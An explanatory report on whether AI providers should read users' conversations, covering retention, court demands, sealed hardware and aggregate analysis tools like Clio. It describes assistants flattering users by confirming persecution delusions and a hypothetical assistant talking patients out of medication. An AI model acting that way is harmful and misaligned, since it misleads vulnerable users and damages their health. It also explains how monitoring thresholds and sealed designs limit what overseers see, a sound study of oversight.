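# Confidential conversations and human oversight of AI assistants: who may read them, and when

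## What is at stake when a provider can read conversations

People use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to write code and plan holidays, and also to talk about illness, debt, failing marriages and thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT alone has more than one billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The provider, the company that runs the assistant, normally keeps a record of each conversation, and in most cases someone there can read it.

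A small share of those records shows a person coming to harm or preparing to harm someone else, and a provider that never reads them will not find out. But if it reads them whenever it likes, it will see some of the most private writing its users have ever produced, and few of them will have expected that. Any rules for handling this conflict have to settle what to keep, who may open it and for what reason, and when to tell anyone outside the company.

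### What the records contain and who might read them

The typed text is only part of the record of a conversation. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The paper's inventory includes the user's messages and the assistant's replies, uploaded files and images, voice recordings, and technical data such as the account, device, IP address, rough location and time of use. It also includes "memory" (stored facts about the user that shape later answers) and safety signals (the flags and scores that monitoring software attaches to a conversation).

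The raw conversation is the full text as the two sides exchanged it, before any summary or removal of personal details. The accompanying data links conversations to one another. An account number and a few time stamps let a provider notice that four strange conversations in one month came from the same person, but they would also let an employee look up a former partner.

Software reads conversations before people do, and reads more of them. Besides the assistant itself, providers run classifiers, programs that score a conversation for signs of a specific problem such as self-harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that trawls through millions of ChatGPT messages. One member used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living". Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI contractors also read chats.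 Outside researchers work mostly from open collections of real chats, and *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that health conditions and passport numbers have been found in them. All five services in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have humans read conversations, but only Gemini warns users of this in its interface.

Unlike all of these readers, police and courts can compel the provider to hand over data. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) explains that US law enforcement can subpoena a company for user data and that the company must comply. Providers also contact the police without being asked. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI commits to notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A decision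 to tell police or another authority about a user is called a referral.

### Confidentiality, anonymity and encryption

Everyday talk about privacy runs these three together, and a provider can offer any one of them without the other two.

Confidentiality restricts who may read something and what they may do with it. A doctor's file is confidential even though it names the patient. Statutes impose this duty on licensed clinicians, but *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support, notes that the same protections do not extend to chatbots. A user's confidentiality therefore comes mostly from the provider's policies and internal rules, and less from general data-protection law.

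Anonymity means that the reader cannot tell who wrote the words. Providers try to achieve it by removing account details and obvious personal information, such as names and addresses, from conversations. How well this works depends on what the remaining text reveals. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) estimates this using simulated conversations based on 240 profiles from a US national health survey. A language model played each person in a chat about their mental health, with instructions to treat personal information as private by default. A separate model then read only the conversation and guessed 21 attributes, including age, occupation, region, depression severity and use of medication. Between 33 and 41 percent of each profile was recoverable, and the first guess was right 76.5 percent of the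 time. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental-health attribute. Long conversations did not expose more than short ones.

These chats were synthetic, and knowing a writer's attributes does not always reveal who she is. A stranger could not name her just from knowing that she is a divorced nurse in the Midwest who takes antidepressants, but somebody who works on her ward might well be able to. It is safer to assume only that most readers will not recognise the writer of a de-identified conversation.

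Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Encrypting the connection to the server, or the disks inside it, protects conversations from a thief who taps the line or steals a drive. It does not stop the provider's own staff from reading them while the provider holds the key. The provider normally does hold it, because the assistant has to work on readable text to answer.

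When the contractors Cox describes read a chat, the user has some anonymity but no confidentiality from them. The contractors see no usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before a chat reaches them, though it concedes that sensitive details still get through.

### The case for keeping conversations closed

The main argument for confidentiality is that people who think someone is watching say less, and they are likely to leave out the part that matters.

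The cleanest experiment, reported by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues in *It's Only a Computer*, dates from 2014, well before today's assistants. They recruited 239 adults for a health interview with an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer, and others that a colleague in the next room was controlling it and could see and hear them. They independently varied whether a computer or a person was actually in control. After they excluded sessions that had failed or in which the deception had not worked, 154 participants remained. Those who believed a person was in control scored higher on fear of negative evaluation (18.6 against 16.5) and on impression management (59.8 against 56.3). One participant said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Whether a person was actually in control had no effect on either score.

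If people hold back because they believe someone is watching, as that last result suggests, then a provider that reads conversations in secret won't affect their candour until they find out, after which they may become much less candid. But the experiment measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed, and a live observer is a stronger presence than an employee who might open the transcript next month. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* cites field evidence on reporting itself, from a study in which service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessments.

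Newer studies suggest that people don't always open up more to machines. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine the same scripted mental-health consultation, which ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others did not. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 when the doctor was in the room, 4.23 when a doctor was typing and 3.85 with a chatbot. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* cites another result, in which people disclosed equally to chatbots and humans, although they feared judgement from the chatbot less and also trusted it less.

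These findings may be compatible. Alsaad and colleagues measured what an average person expects to do in a scenario someone else wrote, whereas people who confide in assistants have chosen to. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32 percent of AI users had shared something with an assistant that they had kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. CyberInsider reports that the survey used an online panel of 1,944 US adults in June 2026. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and so has a commercial interest in the answer, which is reason for some suspicion of the exact percentage. But confidentiality matters most to the people who confide in assistants, and an average can hide them. Most people might prefer a doctor even if a sizeable minority tells an assistant things it tells nobody else.

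If people stopped confiding in assistants because they feared being read, that would be a chilling effect, in which fear of observation leads people to give up lawful behaviour. Penney's *Chilling Effects* examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics around June 2013, when the press revealed the scale of internet monitoring by the US National Security Agency. Traffic fell at once. For articles about terrorist groups and their techniques, it fell by nearly 30 percent, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), and it fell further for the topics that survey respondents rated most sensitive. These findings may not apply directly to AI assistants, because reading an encyclopedia is different from confiding in an assistant, and an intelligence agency is a more frightening reader than a trust-and-safety team. The closest parallel is probably with users who already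 worry about the state. Some of the women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion, or that the chatbot would flag them.

However, people who doubt their privacy still confide in chatbots. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, of whom 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents did not expect their chats to stay private, yet 47 percent discussed health with ChatGPT and 35 percent discussed their finances. The chilling effect is therefore far from total. None of these studies measured what users stop telling an assistant once they learn that the provider's staff may read their conversations. Some would probably hold back, but the size of this effect is not yet known.

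In the same survey, Tran and colleagues showed each respondent 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT history, varying the recipient, purpose, content and safeguards. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal information made the sharing more acceptable. The purpose had no detectable effect, although the options ranged from personalised advertising to studying the risks of AI to society. A provider should therefore not assume that users will find it more acceptable to have their conversations read if the purpose is safety.

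Confidentiality also protects users from misuse by people with access and from accidents. Published reporting on staff misuse of conversations with AI assistants is limited relative to the concern about it. Cox documented routine reading, not abuse, but also saw leaked internal documents and real user prompts, which shows that the people who handle such material can leak it. Accidents are easier to document. Tran and colleagues recount that the chatbot company WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs on an unprotected cloud system in 2024. They also recount that in August 2025 researchers found Google indexing ChatGPT conversations that contained passport numbers and medical records, and that the users had not realised how widely they were sharing them. Every extra copy made for a reviewer increases the risk of such exposure.

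### The case for reading

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had left a job as a health policy analyst in Washington. Her mother, Laura Reiley, noticed she was anxious and sleeping badly, and blamed the job hunt. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that Rottenberg told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Her chat log was the fullest account of what she had been going through that remained after her death.

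One case cannot show how common this is, but the reasons behind it are ordinary. Adolescents interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* said they told AI things they would not tell other people, often because they felt like a burden. The same qualities that make an assistant easy to confide in also keep the problem hidden from people who might otherwise have noticed it.

A provider that relies on users to report harm, instead of reading conversations, may miss some of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an assistant distorts what a user believes, values or does. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up than the baseline. In one group of severe cases, the assistant spent 30 to 50 or more exchanges confirming stories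 of surveillance and persecution, with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users in that position have no complaint to file because they think they have finally found someone who believes them.

Human oversight of an assistant already in use means that people can notice what it does to its users, understand it and act on it. Individual-scale harm is harm to one person or a few, too rare to change any overall statistic. People can often oversee common harms by tracking counts and trends, but the only evidence of individual-scale harm may be in a handful of conversations.

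Reading conversations does not by itself protect users. The team in the Pulitzer Center's account could not keep up with the material and often read it too late to help. Much protection also needs no human reader. An assistant can immediately refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, and OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that a model update had cut replies that fell short of its standards on mental-health topics by 65 to 80 percent. But the company drew partly on data from real conversations to learn that replies were falling short. The case for reading is strongest when it can reveal a failure that the designers had not thought to test for.

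### How often harm appears

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known rates, with separate figures for users active in a given week and for messages.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
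| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, since one person can show several of these signs. If the first rate still held at one billion weekly users, it would amount to 1.5 million people a week. The rate describes those users' state and does not show that ChatGPT caused it.

To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions, had clinicians review them, and estimated how much of its traffic matched. The company warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the result a lot. Recall is the share of real cases that a system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. Suppose 150,000 people out of 100 million show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector flags all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. Its recall is perfect, but the false flags add about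 100,000 cases, which raises the measured rate from 0.15 to 0.25 percent and leaves precision at only 60 percent.

Sharma and colleagues instead measured what users and assistants say to each other. They ran 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 through Clio, an Anthropic tool for aggregate analysis, which shows analysts only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and software then grouped descriptions of similar behaviour and summarised each group. The researchers found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. They calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean roughly 76,000 and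 300,000 conversations respectively.

A conversation with the potential for distortion may not have caused harm. The rate was 0.048 percent for cases where the distortion seemed to have taken hold, for example because the user had acted on a false belief, and 0.018 percent for cases where users had taken actions they seemed to regret or disown. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, since someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may never come back to say so. The measurements were also somewhat imprecise. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but that is a generous test on a four-level scale. The first screening step kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations, so roughly a tenth were lost before they could be rated. The screening also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious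 intent, on the ground that an assistant should not empower such people anyway. That is sensible for a study of disempowerment, but it means the figures would leave out a user planning an attack.

OpenAI's rates cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's headline figures count people over a week, while Anthropic's count individual conversations, and one person may have dozens of them.

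### What it takes to notice a harm

Some harms are visible in a single message, but others can be recognised only from the whole conversation. If a user writes that they have chosen a date and a method for suicide, a classifier or even a tired reviewer can detect the risk. In the persecution cases that Sharma and colleagues describe, a single reply agreeing that a neighbour's behaviour is odd would look harmless, and a reviewer would have to see the escalation over dozens of exchanges to recognise the harm.

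Some harms emerge over weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern "across conversations" suggests something more worrying. To see such a pattern, a person or an automated system has to link a user's conversations, which removes some of the anonymity that makes bulk study tolerable. Sharma and colleagues worked under privacy restrictions that confined them to single transcripts, so they could not observe slow change in one person. Restrictions like these determine which harms a provider can find, as well as who can read conversations.

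A provider can also miss a harm that nobody has defined, because classifiers are built to detect what their designers described. OpenAI had long tested its models for suicide and self-harm, but it didn't add emotional reliance to the standard tests for new models until October 2025. People had presumably been growing dependent on the assistant before then. Until someone defines a problem, nobody measures it, and it can grow for some time while the conversations are filed under headings such as "relationship advice" or "health questions".

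### Three test cases

Published rates leave out a lot, so it helps to try every method on the same imaginary service, with 100 million weekly users and 1 billion weekly conversations. The numbers are invented, except that Case A uses OpenAI's rate of 0.15 percent of weekly users.

| | Case A: common known harm | Case B: rare unnamed harm | Case C: single dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users affected | 150,000 | 500 | 1 |
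| Share of users | 1 in 667 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Conversations | 150,000 in a week | 1,000 in a week | A few, spread over weeks |
| What noticing takes | Often a single message | Comparing conversations from different users | Linking one user's conversations over time |
| Named already? | Yes | No | Yes |

In Case A, 150,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, each in a single conversation. This is a simplification, because real users would often return to the subject. The provider knows exactly what it is looking for, and there are many cases to find. The difficulties are the volume and the harm that each wrong flag or missed person can cause.

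Case B consists of 500 users with two conversations each, all drawn into a harmful pattern that nobody has named. Suppose the assistant has picked up a reassuring way of talking people with one illness out of their treatment. Each conversation reads like ordinary health advice, and only someone who compares several of them and knows some medicine would see the harm. These 1,000 conversations are one in a million of the week's total. A one percent rise in Case A would add 1,500 conversations, more than all of Case B.

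In Case C, one user is planning violence. Everyone agrees that this is a harm, and classifiers for it exist, but the user never sets out the plan in one place. One week the user asks about a building's opening hours, later expresses anger at a former employer, and after that asks for help with a scene in a story. Any of these messages could come from a harmless person, and on this service nearly all such messages do.

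## Deciding what to keep and who holds the keys

A provider can later decide to stop reading users' conversations it has kept, but it cannot start reading ones it has deleted or never held in readable form. Storage is therefore the first choice to make, because it limits what staff can later study, sample, flag or pass on. It also limits what people outside the company can obtain. A court can override an internal rule about who may open a record, but the provider cannot hand over text it does not have.

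The provider has roughly five options. It can keep conversations for months or years, keep them for about 30 days, or keep nothing. It can also store them encrypted under a key that only the user holds, or process them in sealed hardware, meaning servers designed to stop even their operator from looking inside. The table gives the most that staff could learn about the three test cases under each option if they looked.

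| Option | Case A: common known harm | Case B: rare unnamed harm | Case C: single dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long retention | Count and review cases | Compare users, and search back for earlier victims | Link conversations over months |
| About 30 days | Count and review cases | Compare recent conversations only | Link the last 30 days only |
| No retention | Count flags that software raises during the chat | Nothing to compare | One conversation at a time |
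| Keys held by the user | The same, if ordinary servers write the replies | Only what users choose to share | One conversation at a time |
| Sealed hardware | Only statistics that the design lets out | Only what users report | Nothing, unless the user reports it |

### Keeping conversations for years or for a month

When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from the account at once and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out this rule and a similar one for businesses that build on its models, whose inputs and outputs OpenAI removes from its logs after 30 days. Some of those businesses use a "zero data retention" service, and OpenAI never logs their text. Chats that nobody deletes can last for years, and in late 2025 the company still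 held conversations from December 2022.

The private modes that assistants offer usually keep chats for a short time rather than not at all. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) points out that ChatGPT's temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI can keep them for up to 30 days for safety monitoring. It adds that other providers' retention periods vary but are roughly similar. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, but its article *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* warns that if its classifiers flag a conversation, Anthropic may still use it for enforcement and safety research. A provider can also set different retention rules for different models, as Anthropic does for its powerful Mythos-class models.

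For Case A, a month of records is plenty. The provider already knows what suicidal planning looks like, and new examples arrive every day.

Case B is harder, because the search can begin only after somebody recognises the pattern. Suppose a doctor on the staff notices in June that the assistant has been talking people out of their treatment. With a year of records, the provider could search for the same reassurance in older conversations, work out which model update introduced it, and contact people who may have stopped taking their medicine. With 30 days of records, the provider could fix the assistant but could not contact most of the people already harmed.

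Suppose the user in Case C asks about the building's opening hours on day 1, rages about a former employer on day 20 and asks for help with the violent scene on day 45. On day 45, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days still has the second and third but has deleted the first, the only one that mentions a place.

Some providers might prefer to delete most conversations after a month and keep flagged ones for longer. This would help with Case A, and with Case C if any one message were alarming enough to trigger a flag. It would not help with Case B, which no classifier screens for.

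Storing conversations for longer also gives a thief more to take. The invented service handles a billion conversations a week, so it would hold about 4.3 billion under a 30-day rule and 52 billion after a year. The shorter limit would protect more than nine-tenths of the year's conversations, but it wouldn't make a break-in less likely or protect the conversations still stored when one happened.

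### What police, courts and litigants can demand

Much outside access to user data is legal. Governments send providers several kinds of request. A non-content request, such as a subpoena, seeks details like a user's name, email address and payment information. A content request, such as a search warrant, seeks the text and files themselves. In an emergency request, an agency asks for data to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) allows the company to disclose data in such emergencies without legal process.

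The number of requests to OpenAI has risen quickly. The first row below comes from OpenAI's report for late 2024, and the last from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Requests received by OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests rose elevenfold in eighteen months, though user growth may explain part of the increase. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. The 2026 figures count requests but not disclosures.

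Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025, with 20 for non-content data, 2 for content and no emergency requests. It also received seven preservation requests, in which an agency asks a company to keep an account's data while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process. Under US law, such a request can preserve data for 90 days, so a 30-day deletion rule may not protect a user the police are already investigating.

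For a service of ChatGPT's size, all of these numbers are small. By far the largest known demand for ChatGPT conversations came from newspapers.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In the spring of 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The company could no longer keep its 30-day deletion promise to ordinary users, who had no part in the case. Enterprise and education customers were exempt, as were zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025 but required OpenAI to keep those it had already set aside. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was still storing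 limited data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could open this data.

The publishers also asked for the conversations themselves. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders and rejected OpenAI's argument about user privacy. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), Stein found that Wang had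 "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered the company in March 2026 to produce another 88 million output logs.

OpenAI de-identified the 20 million chats, and the court added other privacy safeguards. But a random sample includes whatever people were writing about. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations they studied. If the same rate held for the 20 million chats, more than 60,000 of them would show such signs. The experiment by Wang, Keedy and colleagues suggests that removing names from these conversations would still leave much of what they reveal about their writers.

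Deleting conversations carries a legal risk once a lawsuit has begun. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* lists among their allegations that the company deleted billions of potentially relevant ChatGPT conversations or made them unsearchable. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main copyright dispute was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November. A provider that wants to delete conversations early should adopt that policy before anyone sues, since a judge may see later deletion as destroying evidence.

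### Keeping nothing, or nothing readable

A provider that keeps no conversations has none to lose or hand over later. On ordinary servers, though, the text still reaches the provider in readable form, so users have to trust it not to make a copy.

Software can still act during the conversation. A classifier can recognise suicidal planning, the assistant can respond, and the provider can count the conversation without saving any of the text. The provider would know roughly how large Case A was and whether it was growing, but it could not check whether the flags were correct, because the conversations would be gone. In Cases B and C, it would have no conversations to compare or link.

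Users can keep their conversations without letting the provider read them if the chats are encrypted with a key that the user holds. Confer, an assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, generates and stores the key on the user's device, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*. Proton's Lumo also encrypts saved chats so that Proton cannot read them. Apple keeps Siri chat logs only on the device and in end-to-end encrypted iCloud storage, according to Preston's *Apple's AI pitch will live or die by its privacy promise* (2026).

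With this arrangement a user can show an old conversation to a doctor or send it to the provider with a complaint, which is impossible when nobody keeps anything. One of the 500 people in Case B might do so after a relapse. But the provider would then have a single conversation that reads like ordinary health advice, and it could not look for the others. Families may also be unable to read a relative's conversations. Under this design Sophie Rottenberg's parents would have needed her device or key to read her chat log.

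Even with encrypted storage, the server needs readable text to write a reply, so whoever runs it could in principle copy the text before encrypting it. According to heise online's *Confer*, this is why Confer also uses sealed hardware.

### How sealed hardware works

The technical name is a trusted execution environment: a part of a server that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and the people who administer it. WhatsApp's version, Private Processing, is among the best documented. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) and Christakis and Swire describe what happens when someone sends a request:

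1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. It connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can see who is connecting but cannot read the message. Meta receives the encrypted message but cannot see who sent it.
3. Before sending any content, the phone asks the server's hardware for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. This check is called remote attestation. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of approved versions, and if they do not match it sends nothing.
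4. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that it shares only with the sealed environment.
5. Software inside decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the reply leaves in encrypted form.
6. The system clears the message from memory and writes nothing to disk.

The third and fourth steps matter most. In an ordinary service the operator has the key and promises to use it properly, but here only software that has passed the check gets one. Some systems use a separate service to release the keys. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google design in which this service runs in sealed hardware and releases decryption keys only to processing steps that the user's device has approved. To read the data, an employee would have to change the software, which would change its fingerprint, so it would not receive the keys.

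Attestation proves which software is running but not that it is harmless, so somebody has to read the code. Christakis and Swire report that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's system, eight of them high-severity. One would have let a malicious program on the host machine read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the message-summarising service, an earlier use of the same design. NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service stored nothing, but noted that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not colluding.

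The hardware can fail as well. Meta concedes that researchers have "repeatedly demonstrated the ability to bypass TEE guarantees", and that someone with physical access to the machines might also bypass these protections. InfoQ (2025) reports a commenter's worry that the chip manufacturer holds keys that it could share, willingly or under compulsion. A small amount of information also leaves the system by design, because engineers need error logs to keep the service running. Meta filters the logs so that only approved lines get out.

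Sealed hardware is therefore weaker than encryption between two phones, where no server holds the key, but much stronger than a privacy policy. A curious employee cannot open a conversation, and the provider has no stored copy to hand over if a court orders it to produce one.

### Which assistants use it

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its devices, and ran it on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple devices will still trust only software Apple has approved, and that outside researchers will be able to inspect all of that software and access live machines in a research mode. The protections on Google's machines were incomplete at launch, and Apple planned to add the rest in stages during a summer preview.

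Google launched its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) lists suggestions in Magic Cue and summaries in the Recorder app, both on Pixel phones, as early uses. Neither resembles a long conversation about a private matter such as a marriage.

Meta came closer to that in May 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for talking to its assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), Meta promised that "not even Meta" could read these chats and said the feature would roll out over the following months. Christakis and Swire call it the first real-world deployment of its kind in a consumer chatbot, though Confer had already combined sealed hardware with user-held keys on a far smaller scale.

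Incognito Chat keeps nothing after the user leaves. That protects the user, but it is inconvenient for anyone who wants an assistant to remember their illness or legal case. Google is working on a solution. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a layer of persistent memory for its sealed system. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes this memory as still a plan. Sealed systems would then start to store personal information, though not in a form Google could read.

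This could matter for Case C. An assistant with sealed memory might see the opening hours, the former employer and the violent scene together. It could refuse to help or try to calm the user down, but nobody at the provider would know that it had reason to do so.

### Help without a human reader

Even a sealed assistant can help a user in a crisis. Christakis and Swire explain that Meta's model can refuse a request inside the sealed environment, and that separate classifiers running there can also trigger a refusal. For suicide and self-harm, models are usually trained to direct people to expert help instead of refusing outright. The system can also temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get round its safeguards. All of this can happen within seconds, at any hour, without a stranger reading the conversation.

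For most people in Case A, this may be the most useful thing any arrangement can offer. A human reviewer would probably arrive later, if at all.

However, nobody finds out when the response fails. If the assistant handles 99 percent of the 150,000 people in Case A well, the other 1,500 get a bad answer, perhaps because they described their plans indirectly or presented them as fiction. With readable records, staff could sample the conversations, find the failures and correct the model. In a sealed system, the same failures could recur every week. A model inside the system could grade the replies and report only totals, much as Google's system releases private statistics about voice recordings, but it would check only for failures somebody had thought to describe.

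The remaining route is for the user to report a conversation by sending it to Meta. This works when the user knows the answer was wrong, but the people in Case B would be grateful for the reassurance and so probably wouldn't report it. In Case C, the assistant might refuse one request, but the user could look for the information elsewhere, and no one would be able to warn the former employer.

Christakis and Swire conclude that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when a provider decides what its classifiers look for and how its model responds. Outsiders could examine those decisions without seeing any user's conversation. This seems right, but tests would cover only the failures that the designers or their examiners could imagine, and none of them imagined the failure in Case B.

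They also notice that liability can give companies a reason to avoid monitoring conversations. Many of the recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the provider knew or should have known. Careful monitoring creates records that a plaintiff can use, while sealed hardware leaves the provider knowing much less. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have foreseen the harm. There's no evidence that Meta chose its design for this reason, and the privacy benefit is real either way, but a company's motives deserve some scrutiny when it is eager to know less.

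Incognito Chat is optional. Offering a mode that nobody can read alongside an ordinary one lets people choose, but those who choose the unreadable mode will probably not be typical users. Someone who is ashamed, or afraid of being reported, has more reason than most to choose it. The provider's figures for suicidal planning would then come only from people using the ordinary mode, and a fall in the rate might mean only that the worst conversations had moved to the other one.

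## Studying conversations in bulk without reading them

A provider that keeps readable conversations can study them without showing them to its staff. The best-documented example is Clio, the Anthropic tool that Sharma and colleagues used to study disempowerment, introduced in 2024 and since renamed Anthropic Insights. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool to Google Trends, which summarises what people search for without exposing anyone's searches.

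Besides privacy, Clio has the advantage of grouping whatever users bring up, so it could in principle reveal a harm nobody has named, such as the one in Case B.

### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Suppose one of the 500 people in Case B is a school librarian with epilepsy, in a town of 4,000. She has had no seizures for two years. One Sunday she tells the assistant that her tablets make her foggy at work and asks whether she still needs them. Over a dozen messages, it tells her that many people do well without medicine after two years without seizures, and that nobody knows her body better than she does. She thanks it and writes that she will stop taking them on Friday.

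Clio starts with a sample of conversations, usually a random one. A small Claude model then answers questions about each conversation. Anthropic calls these questions facets. Some facets, such as the number of messages, need no model. Others are open-ended, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other proper nouns.

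The librarian's conversation might be summarized as "The user's overall request for the assistant is to explain the side effects of epilepsy medication and whether it is still needed." This leaves out her job and her town, as intended. It also leaves out the assistant's reply and her decision to stop taking the medication on Friday, because the question was only about what she wanted. A question about what the assistant advised would have produced a different summary.

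Next, a second model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so if each list is treated as a point in space, related summaries lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into k clusters. It picks k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Every conversation ends up in some cluster, even if it fits badly. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample but keeps the values secret, because abusers could use them to work out how much they could do before their activity formed its own cluster.

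The librarian's summary might land among 2,000 others about the side effects of medicines. Perhaps ten of those come from Case B.

Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. The librarian's cluster is large enough to keep. If the ten Case B conversations had formed their own cluster, Clio would have dropped it at this step.

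A larger Claude model writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description for each remaining cluster. To find what makes the cluster distinctive, it compares 50 summaries drawn at random from inside it with 50 from just outside. There is about a 22 percent chance that the 50 from inside include any of the ten Case B summaries, and one that was included would look like the rest. The title might be "Explain medication side effects and long-term treatment needs".

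Finally, a model checks each title and description for personal details. It scores them from 1 to 5 on how hard it would be to identify anyone, and 3 or above passes. Distressing subjects can pass if they don't identify anyone. In one example in the model's instructions, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because it could fit many people. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to give a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy for free text, so they rely on several imperfect layers and on testing. Google's later system, Urania, does provide such a guarantee.

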